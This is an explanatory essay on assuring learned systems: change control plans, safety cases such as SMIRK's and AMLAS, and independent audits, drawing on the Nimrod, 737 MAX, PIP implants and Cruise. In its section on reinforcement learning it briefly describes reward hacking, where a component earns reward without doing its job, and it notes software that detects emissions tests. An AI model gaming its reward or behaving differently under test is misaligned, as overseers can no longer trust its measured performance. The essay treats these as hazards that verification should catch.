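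A fault can stay hidden for a long time, as one did in Abbott glucose sensors that read too low. Abbott traced the fault to one production line and estimated that it affected about three million sensors in the United States. By the time it announced the problem in November 2025, the company knew of more than 700 serious injuries worldwide. A false low reading looks like a real one to the wearer, and a doctor who treats the resulting high blood sugar may not suspect the sensor. A manufacturer can find such a fault sooner by comparing readings from each production batch with finger-prick tests.

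### When a change needs approval

After every update, someone has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies. American nuclear plants have a formal test for this. An operator needs the regulator's approval before making a change only if the change meets one of several criteria, such as causing more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or creating the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result. The operator has to consider what even a small software change could do.

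For most medical devices, the FDA requires a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for learned software, which developers may want to retrain several times a year. In 2022, Congress therefore authorised predetermined change control plans, which the FDA approves together with the device. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
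2. A protocol for making them, including the data, the retraining method, the tests and the limits a new version must meet.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes could affect each other.

The manufacturer of a hospital alarm might get FDA approval for a plan to retrain it every six months on data from new patients. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission; otherwise, it has to keep the old version. The plan would not cover using the alarm for children if the FDA had approved it only for adults.

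This is a good compromise as long as the limits are strict. A badly written plan might let the detection rate fall by one percentage point with each version. After ten updates, it could drop from 90 to 80 percent even though every update followed the plan. Manufacturers should therefore compare each version with the one the FDA originally examined. They also need new test patients, and someone outside the company should check a sample of the results.

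American carmakers don't need approval to send new software to cars over the air. They certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly gets involved once there is a sign of a defect. The company must then file a recall, even if the remedy is a download that takes minutes. Waymo had fixed the school bus fault in all its cars weeks before it filed its recall. Quick remote fixes are useful because owners often ignore letters asking them to visit a garage. But NHTSA doesn't test the remedy before the company releases it. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. Four months later, NHTSA began investigating whether the new software was adequate, after more crashes in cars that had it.

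Carmakers could agree on a change plan with the regulator in advance, because they should not have to wait months for permission to correct a dangerous fault. Under the plan, they could release urgent corrections at once, with a restriction on where the cars drive until they have tested the new version. They would need evidence before widely releasing a change to how the car predicts or steers.

### Minimum practice

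Developers should publish the stages of a release and the number of incidents that would stop each one. No stage should involve more use than all the earlier stages combined until the upper bound on serious harm is acceptable. Updates to a fleet should start with a small, varied group of units, and operators should be able to restore the previous version or put every unit in a safe state.

Operators should report what goes wrong and also how much they use a system, by month, place and software version. Teoh and colleagues want mileage reported by month, location and type of operation. The software version matters because it is hard to judge the latest update from an incident rate that combines several years of software. Reports should include near misses and safeguards that failed without causing harm, and other operators of similar equipment should receive these reports.

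The developer should state which hazards each change could affect and which earlier evidence still applies. If the developer can't do this, the new version should go back to supervised use.

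## The safety case

A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It records what each piece of evidence is for. Without that record, a developer can't work out which evidence still applies after a software change. British law has required a safety case for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, following the Piper Alpha fire, which killed 167 people in 1988.

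In a safety case, the developer has to explain how the tests relate to the hazards, so that someone else can check the connection. A hazard analysis, a test report and a list of safeguards are not enough on their own, because a reader can't tell from them whether the tests dealt with the hazards.

### The parts of the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a statement that is either true or false. "The detector finds 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres" is a claim, but "The detector is robust" is too vague to be one until somebody specifies what would show it to be false. Evidence is a document or result that establishes a fact, such as a test report or a mathematical proof. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, usually through several smaller claims.

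An assumption is a claim that the safety argument depends on but does not support, for example that the car's brakes work. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, for example that all the test pictures show sunny days.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a test might show that the alarm missed 16 percent of last year's sepsis patients. The useful claim is that it will miss about 16 percent next year, which depends on next year's patients and staff being similar. It is easy to leave out this step because it seems obvious.

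### A pedestrian detector from top claim to test result

Companies rarely publish complete safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the learned part of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects something that the car will hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the novelty detector, rejects unfamiliar images. The car brakes if the first network finds a pedestrian and the second accepts the image. SMIRK's operating domain is a country road in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

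The hazard analysis found two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. The top claim is therefore that the component recognises pedestrians well enough for the car to brake when it should, and only then. Here is a shortened version of the case below that claim:

| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It misses at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres | It missed 3.2 percent in pictures kept back for the final test | The pictures show only three simulated people |
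| It makes at most one false detection in 1,000 images | It made about one in 7,000 | The only other objects were cubes and pyramids |
| In 99 percent of five-image sequences, it misses a pedestrian at most once | It missed one more often in 2.3 percent of sequences | The claim allows only 1 percent |
| The complete car brakes for pedestrians | It braked in all 50 simulated runs | All the simulated people look the same to the radar |

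The argument assumes that the radar picks up every pedestrian in the car's path and that the car stays inside its operating domain.

The third claim is false as written. Borg and colleagues' requirement allows 1 percent, but they compared the result with a limit of 3 percent and reported a pass. One of the two figures is presumably a mistake, and whether the result passes depends on which one. The fourth claim has little evidence to support it. Even if the 50 runs were independent, the true rate of failing to brake could be as high as 6 percent.

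The guard is the weakest part of the safety case. The developers needed it because the detector made false detections at twice the permitted rate without it. But it also raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 percent. Nearly all the additional misses were pictures of one figure, a construction worker. In about 67,600 pictures of him at all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses for a woman in business clothes rose from 74 to 87. The guard probably treated him as an anomaly because nobody in the training pictures wore work clothes.

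Road workers are more likely than most people to be standing on a country road. The detector still met the 7 percent limit because the limit applies to an average. The developers' log of known weaknesses lists partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and objects at close range, but not road workers. The developers do warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

### The six stages of AMLAS

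Borg and colleagues built their case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the component does, where it will work and which of the system's safety requirements it has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turn these into measurable limits for the component, such as the 7 percent limit on missed pedestrians.
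3. **Data.** They specify data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. SMIRK's data had to include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres.
4. **Learning.** They train the component, record their design choices and compare candidate versions on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** They test the chosen version independently, on data that had no influence on its training.
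6. **Deployment.** They install it in the complete system, run realistic scenarios and log the errors they expect.

At each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their evidence, and the completed patterns together form the safety case. If a stage fails, they return to an earlier one. The method produces 34 documents, datasets and other items, which is a lot of work for one component on an empty road.

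AMLAS requires developers to set limits before they know the results, but doesn't specify how strict those limits should be. SMIRK's developers took their target of 93 percent accuracy from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving it from a tolerable number of deaths, and then checked that it was workable.

### The extension to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a component learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a version of AMLAS adapted for such components. The main changes are in the middle stages.

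Engineers usually can't label a single steering command as right or wrong, so the safety requirements apply to whole sequences of actions. There is also no fixed dataset. Developers write a plan for training and another for internal testing, and a separate team writes a verification plan that the developers don't see. If a simulator supplies the experience, the requirements for accurate and complete data apply to the simulator.

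Developers also have to record the reward formula, because a component can earn reward without doing its job properly, which researchers call reward hacking. The verification team therefore measures outcomes such as collisions instead of reward, and tests the component in situations likely to cause trouble. After installation, engineers log the sequence of actions that led to each failure.

Imrie and colleagues tried this on a simulated delivery vehicle:

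| | Required | Developers' test | General verification | Verification starting near an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missions that reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Time steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.9 on average | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
| Missions ending in a collision | At most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

They concluded that the vehicle did not meet its requirements near an obstacle and that its developers should go back to stage three. The separate team had found a weakness that random tests missed.

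The earlier passes are also less convincing than they look. The developers ran 1,000 trials, and a vehicle with a true success rate of 59 percent would pass that test about one time in four. The limit of 20 time steps applies to every mission, so an average of 16 doesn't show that every mission met it. The 57.6 percent success rate, from only 250 trials, could also be partly bad luck, but even the average time in unsafe zones was too long.

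### The system around the component

A car can be dangerous even if its detector meets all the detector's requirements. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes York's wider approach, in which AMLAS covers only the learned parts and the main process, SACE, covers the whole system. Engineers define the operating context, look for hazardous scenarios, describe how the system will stay safe, set its safety requirements and design it. They then deal with component failures and with operation outside the intended conditions, and finally verify the result. For example, SMIRK's case assumed daylight, but a SACE case would have to cover a car still on the road at dusk.

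Two more processes connect SACE with AMLAS. With SAUS, engineers look for dangerous errors in a system's picture of its surroundings, such as placing a cyclist a metre too far to the right. With SADA, they look for decisions that would be dangerous even if that picture were perfect, such as overtaking the cyclist too closely. A fifth process, SOCA, covers ethical questions such as whether the people who bear the risk also benefit. By 2024, engineers had much more experience with AMLAS than with SACE.

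UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, applies to products such as driverless cars that work without human supervision. It requires a safety case covering the product's whole life, including maintenance, software updates and encounters with people who never chose to use it. The standard contains long lists of topics and common mistakes that a developer has to consider. Some are mandatory, and the developer can leave out many others only with a written reason. It doesn't set a required number of test miles or a maximum crash rate.

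The standard also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether a claim still holds during use. Suppose a driverless car's safety case includes the claim that the car stays behind a stopped school bus. If a car drives past one, the claim is false even if no child was nearby, and the developer has to correct both the safety case and the car.

This matters more for learned systems than for older machines. Lee and colleagues write that conventional safety cases depend on a stable design, whereas engineers discover much of what a large language model can do only after training it. A hospital or power station that uses another company's model may also receive an update it did not request, and its safety case then describes software it no longer runs.

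Neither York's approach nor UL 4600 determines how much evidence is enough. McDermid and colleagues admit this about their own work. An assessor must therefore judge whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

### How doubt adds up

Suppose a safety case depends on five claims: the hazard list is complete, the limits are strict enough, the test data resemble real use, the results are correct, and the installed version is the tested one. If an assessor is 95 percent sure of each, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

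0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

Suppose a safety case depends on five independent claims, and an assessor is 95 percent sure of each. The assessor can then be only about 77 percent sure that all five are true. With ten such claims, the figure falls to about 60 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all five, the assessor has to be about 99 percent sure of each.

If the doubts are not independent, confidence that all five claims are true can be anywhere from 75 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if one mistake would make all five false together, and 75 percent if the doubts never overlap. Assuming no overlap is the cautious choice, and Bloomfield and Rushby list this kind of worst-case calculation among the ways to assess confidence.

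A result of 77 percent means there is a 23 percent chance that the argument has failed to show that the system is safe. This differs from a 23 percent chance that the system is dangerous, because the system may be safe even if the argument fails, though nobody is entitled to rely on that possibility.

Separate arguments for the same claim can reduce doubt about it. If the assessor is 80 percent sure that each of two independent arguments is sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 96 percent. But if both arguments depend on the same simulator, an error in the simulator can invalidate both.

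These calculations start from personal judgments, so their precision is misleading. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that all of them could produce implausible answers. Bloomfield and Rushby call the available methods "fairly weak" and use them mainly to decide where more work is worthwhile. The arithmetic is still a good reason to prefer short arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core contains too little fissile material. That argument is far more convincing than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely.

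### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer of the Nimrod aircraft, prepared its safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of the official inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and another 30 percent unclassified, yet it presented the work as finished, and the ministry's staff accepted it. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown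 for over 30 years, and they used the safety case to document this belief instead of testing it.

Haddon-Cave thought that people who set out to show that an aircraft is safe tend to collect supporting evidence and stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson made the same criticism in 2011 and argued that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe.

But Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He believed a careful one would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the accident. He wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, written by people who knew the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases".

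### Looking for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby agree about the danger, and name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. Their method, Assurance 2.0, lets anyone attach a doubt, called a defeater, to any claim or step in the argument. The team making the case must then refute the defeater with evidence, change the system or the claim, or list the doubt as a residual risk that someone has accepted. The case is unfinished until every defeater has been resolved in one of these ways. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can check whether someone has already addressed their doubts.

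For SMIRK, a reviewer could have written the defeater "The guard rejects people whose clothes differ from those in the training pictures." The test results support this defeater, so the developers would have had to retrain the guard, replace it, or disclose that the system often misses road workers.

The method also requires assessors to consider how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose an inspection approves 90 percent of adequate designs but also 60 percent of inadequate ones. An approval should then raise an assessor's confidence that a design is adequate from 50 percent to only 60 percent. If the inspection approved just 5 percent of inadequate designs, the same approval would raise confidence to about 95 percent, so one approval from a strict inspection can be stronger evidence than several from lenient ones.

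Defeaters work only if somebody thinks of them, and authors can fill a case with weak doubts that are easy to refute. Outsiders should therefore write some of the defeaters, or prepare a counter-case arguing that the system is unsafe. Someone must also be able to refuse approval. People signed off the Nimrod's safety case even though the hazards it left open were in effect defeaters.

### Whether safety cases improve safety

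There is very little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since platforms have needed safety cases, but none had happened there before Piper Alpha either. Britain also moved responsibility for offshore safety to a different regulator at about the same time, so the effects of the two changes would be hard to separate.

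David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill reviewed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017), a report for NASA. They organised their findings around seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, with evidence for and against each. Opinions and individual experience are a reasonable basis for trying a method, but they cannot show how many accidents it prevents. SMIRK's safety case cannot show this either, because its developers evaluated it only through workshops and peer review.

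Safety cases are not always essential. Regulators approve American airliners against detailed standards without requiring a case in this form, and the airliners have an excellent safety record. But where no such standards exist, as with most learned components, a developer has to justify its own choice of tests and limits, and a safety case is a sensible place to do so.

Medical devices could provide better evidence. Since 2014, the FDA has asked manufacturers of infusion pumps, which include insulin pumps, to submit a safety case. But the FDA's injury reports don't include the number of pumps in use, so researchers can't easily compare injury rates before and after 2014.

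The best argument for requiring safety cases is therefore that they let other people find mistakes. A reader can discover SMIRK's problem with road workers because its developers published their claims, limits and results together. This benefit disappears if the case is too long to read or if nobody outside the company may examine it.

### What a minimum safety case contains

The length should depend on the danger. A document search tool in a power station may need only a few pages, while a driverless car needs far more. Either way, the case should contain:

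- the exact version of the software, its operating domain and the equipment it depends on
- a top claim specific enough to be proved wrong, and the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk (SMIRK's industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might imply liability)
- for every hazard, the safeguard, the limit it has to meet, the reason for that limit and the test result
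- separate results for the situations and groups of people most at risk
- every assumption, and how operators would notice that it had stopped being true
- the defeaters raised by the authors and by at least one outsider, and what the developer did about each
- the events that suspend the case, such as a supplier's update or a safety indicator beyond its limit
- a summary of a page or two for the people who will use the system, with the reasons for considering it safe and the conditions in which those reasons no longer apply

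## What an independent audit must be able to do

The people who write a safety case are badly placed to find its mistakes, because they already believe its conclusion and their launch date may depend on it. An independent audit is an examination of both the system and its safety case by people who did not build the system and do not gain from its approval.

Auditors need access to the system and its makers, enough expertise to understand what they find, and an income that doesn't depend on a favourable finding. Either the auditors or a regulator who reads their report also needs the authority to stop a release.

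### An audit from start to finish

A company with 300 driverless taxis in a dry, sunny city might want to open in a second city, which has trams and a lot of fog.

The auditors first settle the scope, which has to include the exact software version, the new streets and weather, and people outside the car, such as remote helpers and the crews who clean the sensors. The company can suggest topics but should not be able to remove any, because it might remove topics where it expects problems. The auditors' report should list anything they left out.

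Auditors need access to the raw recordings as well as the company's summaries, to the log of known weaknesses, and to the test results of versions that failed. They should be able to talk to engineers without a manager in the room, and to visit without warning.

Next, the auditors pick the claims in the safety case that would harm the most people if they were wrong, and try to disprove each one. If the company claims that its cars recognise trams at 80 metres, the auditors ask how many of the test pictures show trams in fog. They also check whether each of the company's near misses matches a hazard on the hazard list. If one doesn't, the list is incomplete.

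Two teams working separately can estimate how much both of them have missed:

estimated total of flaws = flaws found by A × flaws found by B ÷ flaws found by both

If team A finds 20 flaws, team B finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Some flaws are likely to be hard for everyone to find, which would make the estimate too low, so it's better to treat it as a minimum.

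The auditors also repeat some of the company's tests, which they choose themselves. If 5 percent of the recorded passes are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, by the rule of three. This calculation does not apply if the company picks the sample. Some tests should be new to the company. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars whose software could detect an official emissions test and cut pollution during the test. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. A driving system can also do unusually well on a familiar test track even if nobody intended to cheat.

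Auditors can inspect the organisation by tracing a single warning, such as a near miss from six months ago, to find out who reported it, who decided what to do, and whether the resulting change ever reached the cars. They should also ask who can delay a launch, whether anyone has done so, and what happened to that person afterwards.

Every finding needs a deadline and a named person responsible for it. Missing evidence about trams in fog should block the launch, while the company might have a month to correct an outdated guide for fire crews. The company may dispute a finding, but someone outside it has to decide who is right.

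Finally, the auditors return and test the repairs, because a written assurance from the company is not enough. An auditor could have asked AECL for the calculation behind its claim about the Therac-25's new switches and kept the machines out of use until AECL provided it.

### Another person, another department, another organisation

How independent the auditor should be of the developers depends on how dangerous the system could be. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the normal process for critical systems requires technical and organisational separation between development and verification, to a degree that varies with criticality.

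IEC 61508 distinguishes three degrees of independence for functional safety assessors. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under review. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has its own management and resources. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, adds a "different team" degree, in which the assessor reports to a different immediate superior from the people who did the work.

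| IEC 61508 level | Minimum independence of the assessor | ISO 26262 level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Another person | ASIL A | No assessment required |
| SIL 2 | Another person or department | ASIL B | Another person (assessment recommended, not required) |
| SIL 3 | Another department or organisation | ASIL C | Another team |
| SIL 4 | Another organisation | ASIL D | Another department or organisation |

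(A SIL and an ASIL in the same row are not equivalent.) For the earlier stages of a project, such as the hazard analysis, IEC 61508 bases the assessor's required independence directly on the possible harm. Another person can do the assessment if the worst outcome is a minor injury, but the assessor must come from another organisation if very many people could die.

Where IEC 61508 gives two options, the choice depends on experience with similar designs, complexity, and the novelty of the design and technology. For a neural network in a car or a hospital, all of these favour the stricter option, so its developers should normally choose it.

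Tying an assessor's independence to a calculated safety level creates a loophole. In the earlier example of a grid battery that could explode, the safety function needed SIL 3 if someone was always nearby, but only SIL 2 if people were there a tenth of the time. An engineer who argues for the lower exposure therefore gets a less independent assessor. ISO 26262 deals with this for cars by requiring someone from another department or organisation to review the hazard analysis at every level.

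Even for ASIL D, a carmaker can use its own staff for an audit if their department is separate in management, resources and authority over release. An outside firm is not necessarily more independent than such a department, because it may want the carmaker to hire it again.

### Inspectors, certifiers and self-certification

Different industries have made very different choices about who examines a product and who pays for it.

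| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays the examiner | Before use | During use | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear inspector | The state employs inspectors and charges plant owners by law | The regulator reviews the design before licensing it | Inspectors work at the plant | The regulator can order a shutdown |
| Notified body for European medical devices | The manufacturer chooses and pays a firm that a government has designated | The firm examines the factory and the design documents of riskier devices | Yearly audits, and an unannounced visit at least every five years | The firm can withdraw its certificate, but only a national authority can order a recall |
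| Vehicle type approval | The manufacturer applies to one country's authority and usually pays a test laboratory | The authority reviews tests and documents | The authority checks that production matches the approved type | The authority can refuse or withdraw approval |
| US vehicle self-certification | There is no outside examiner | The manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the standards | The regulator investigates suspected defects | The regulator can order a recall |

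Nuclear inspectors have the best access. American plants must give the regulator's resident inspectors immediate access, equivalent to what regular employees have, and staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

Good access and full authority are still not enough if the regulator hesitates. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspected cracks at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to shut it by the end of the year. The commission then let it run until February 2002. After the shutdown, workers found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the delay.

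Type approval suits products that a laboratory can test in a few weeks. Driverless cars are hard to test this way, so the EU has added other duties. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses the relevant hazards and whether its simulation results are valid. Manufacturers also have to report data from vehicles in use.

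Under self-certification, the first outside examination comes only after something has gone wrong. The National Academies committee contrasts NHTSA, which often gets involved near the end of a car's development, with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which is generally involved early. The committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is sufficiently safe before it is widely used. American self-certification is quick and cheap, and it works tolerably well for a seat belt because anyone can buy the car and repeat the test, but nobody outside the company can repeat a test of a robotaxi's decisions.

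### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Airliners became very safe under this system, so delegation is not reckless in itself. But Boeing paid and promoted the people who represented the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of those who answered said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report.

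During development, Boeing changed MCAS, the flight-control program involved in both 737 MAX crashes, so that it could move the tail about four times as far each time it activated. The transportation department's inspector general later found that key FAA certification engineers had not known about the change. The analysis behind the approval was also poor. Bloomfield and Rushby call the crashes an "egregious" example of failing to deal with a hazard, in this case a fault in a single sensor.

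The FAA had all the authority it needed, but it lacked access to the changed design, and its examiners had something to lose by objecting. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and banned them from interfering with employees who act on the agency's behalf.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. It had approval to use medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone. Its notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm separate from TÜV SÜD, which later audited Waymo.

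TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance and never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's founder admitted to police that he had told staff to hide the truth from the auditors. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

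A woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. This seems right, because PIP could not have used silicone it hadn't bought. In 2017, the European Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices and records, but had to act on evidence of a problem. The audit lacked sufficient access, though TÜV Rheinland could have asked for more than it did. It also had a weak incentive to look harder, since PIP had chosen and paid it.

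The EU now requires at least one unannounced visit every five years. If the visit comes at a random time, a factory that cheats for two years has about a 60 percent chance of not being visited while it is cheating.

### Who pays

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested how auditors' incentives affect their reports. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied,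 and the factories reduced their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show which change mattered most. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the quality of a safety case. But the experiment was randomised, and it tested a cheap remedy for the exact weakness that PIP exploited.

### Cruise's account of a collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

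Cruise met regulators the next day. Its staff tried to play them the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees already knew about it. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's motor vehicle department, which said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine to settle a criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

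California had the authority to stop Cruise and used it within weeks of the accident, but it lacked direct access to the evidence and depended on the company's own account. If operators had been required to hand over the complete recording within a day of any serious injury, the state would not have needed to establish what was said in a meeting.

### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation for driverless vehicles (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation becomes law unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect no earlier than about the end of January 2027.

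A parallel text is meant to suit countries without type approval too, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country decides whether to adopt it into its own law. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley Austin, says the United States "almost certainly will not".

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must have a safety management system, a set of procedures and responsibilities for handling risk, and that it must be audited over the full life of the product. The January draft of the parallel text included periodic independent audits by people inside and outside the company. Sidley writes that authorities could also demand demonstrations or further tests, and that cars had to store safety data that authorities could retrieve in a standard format. This data could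 give regulators what they lacked in the Cruise case.

The rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with a pass mark, according to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). That is reasonable, since no fixed list of tests could cover city traffic, but it makes the audit depend heavily on the auditor's skill. At an earlier meeting, in January 2026, Britain's representative explained that the regulation's competence requirement applies only to the authority that grants an approval, not to authorities in other countries that receive it. A manufacturer could therefore seek approval from the least demanding authority and use it elsewhere.

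Small changes in the official guidance could also make the audits weaker. Proposed edits published by GlobalAutoRegs would replace a sentence about actively developing competence through structured training with a reference to "the existence and maintenance" of training plans. Another edit would remove the word "effective" from "effective communication channels". These are only proposals, and they may be meant to bring the guidance closer to the legal text. But an auditor who follows them could approve a company because it has a training plan, even if its staff are badly trained.

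Workshops on applying the rules began on 15 October 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Their joint secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing and certification firms, and OICA, which represents carmakers. Both organisations know the subject well and have a commercial interest in what counts as a sufficient audit.

### The British Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its duties depend on further regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to apply the full scheme in the second half of 2027.

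The Act doesn't prescribe an outside audit of the safety case. It relies on government authorisation before use and investigative powers afterwards. Investigators can demand information, interview people and, with a warrant, search premises. The government can suspend an authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds required information, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Separate inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

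These powers would work well against a company that behaves as Cruise did. They would help less with an honest mistake in a safety case, because investigators can only get answers to the questions they know to ask. How well the Act deals with honest mistakes will depend on how closely officials examine a system before they authorise it.

### What outsiders can learn from Waymo's audits

In November 2025, Waymo said it had become the first driverless-car developer to complete independent audits of its safety case programme and its remote assistance. The auditor was TÜV SÜD, a large German testing and certification company. According to Waymo's announcement, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Safety Audit of Waymo Comes to Some Surprising Findings Not* (2025), the work took several months. EVMagz, a trade site, reported that TÜV SÜD had found the safety case programme in line with an industry group's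 best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard on how such cases are structured.

Waymo (2025) described the purpose of its audit as verifying "our methods and processes". That is useful, but it does not show that the cars are safe, because a company can follow a good procedure for writing safety cases and still write one that contains a false assumption.

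Events tested both programmes within about two months. Waymo's remote helpers fell behind during San Francisco's power cut, and one gave a car in Austin the wrong answer about a school bus. Neither event proves that the audit was careless. TÜV SÜD may have warned Waymo about sudden surges in requests, or surges may have been outside the audit's scope. Outsiders can't tell from an announcement and a few approving words from the auditor.

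An earlier audit by TÜV SÜD, announced by Waymo (2024), went beyond documents in reviewing Waymo's programme for working with police, fire and ambulance crews. The auditors took part in closed-course tests where the cars had to recognise officers' instructions and handle accident scenes, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). A year later, during the power cut, emergency dispatchers still got stuck on hold when they called Waymo's hotline, a problem that a test with one car and one officer cannot reveal.

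Waymo deserves credit for inviting auditors when no federal law required it. But a company that commissions an audit voluntarily can choose the auditor, the scope and what to publish.

### Objections

Audits are expensive, particularly for small companies. Suppose a thorough yearly audit of a driverless fleet costs $5 million (an invented figure). At their spring 2026 pace, Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, so the audit would cost about 2.5 cents a mile. For a new company that drives a million miles a year, it would cost $5 a mile. It makes sense to match the audit to the possible harm, so 20 cars with specialists behind the wheel need a much smaller audit than 3,000 with no one behind the wheel.

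The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Most people who understand learned driving software work for companies that make it. The EU had the same problem when it tightened its rules on medical devices. Notified bodies could not process all the applications, and in 2023 the EU postponed deadlines from 2024 to as late as 2028 for some products. A country that demands audits before it has enough auditors will get either long delays or superficial audits. It can audit the most dangerous systems first and pay auditors enough to compete with developers. Not every auditor needs to understand neural networks, since some checks, such as examining PIP's invoices, only require an accountant.

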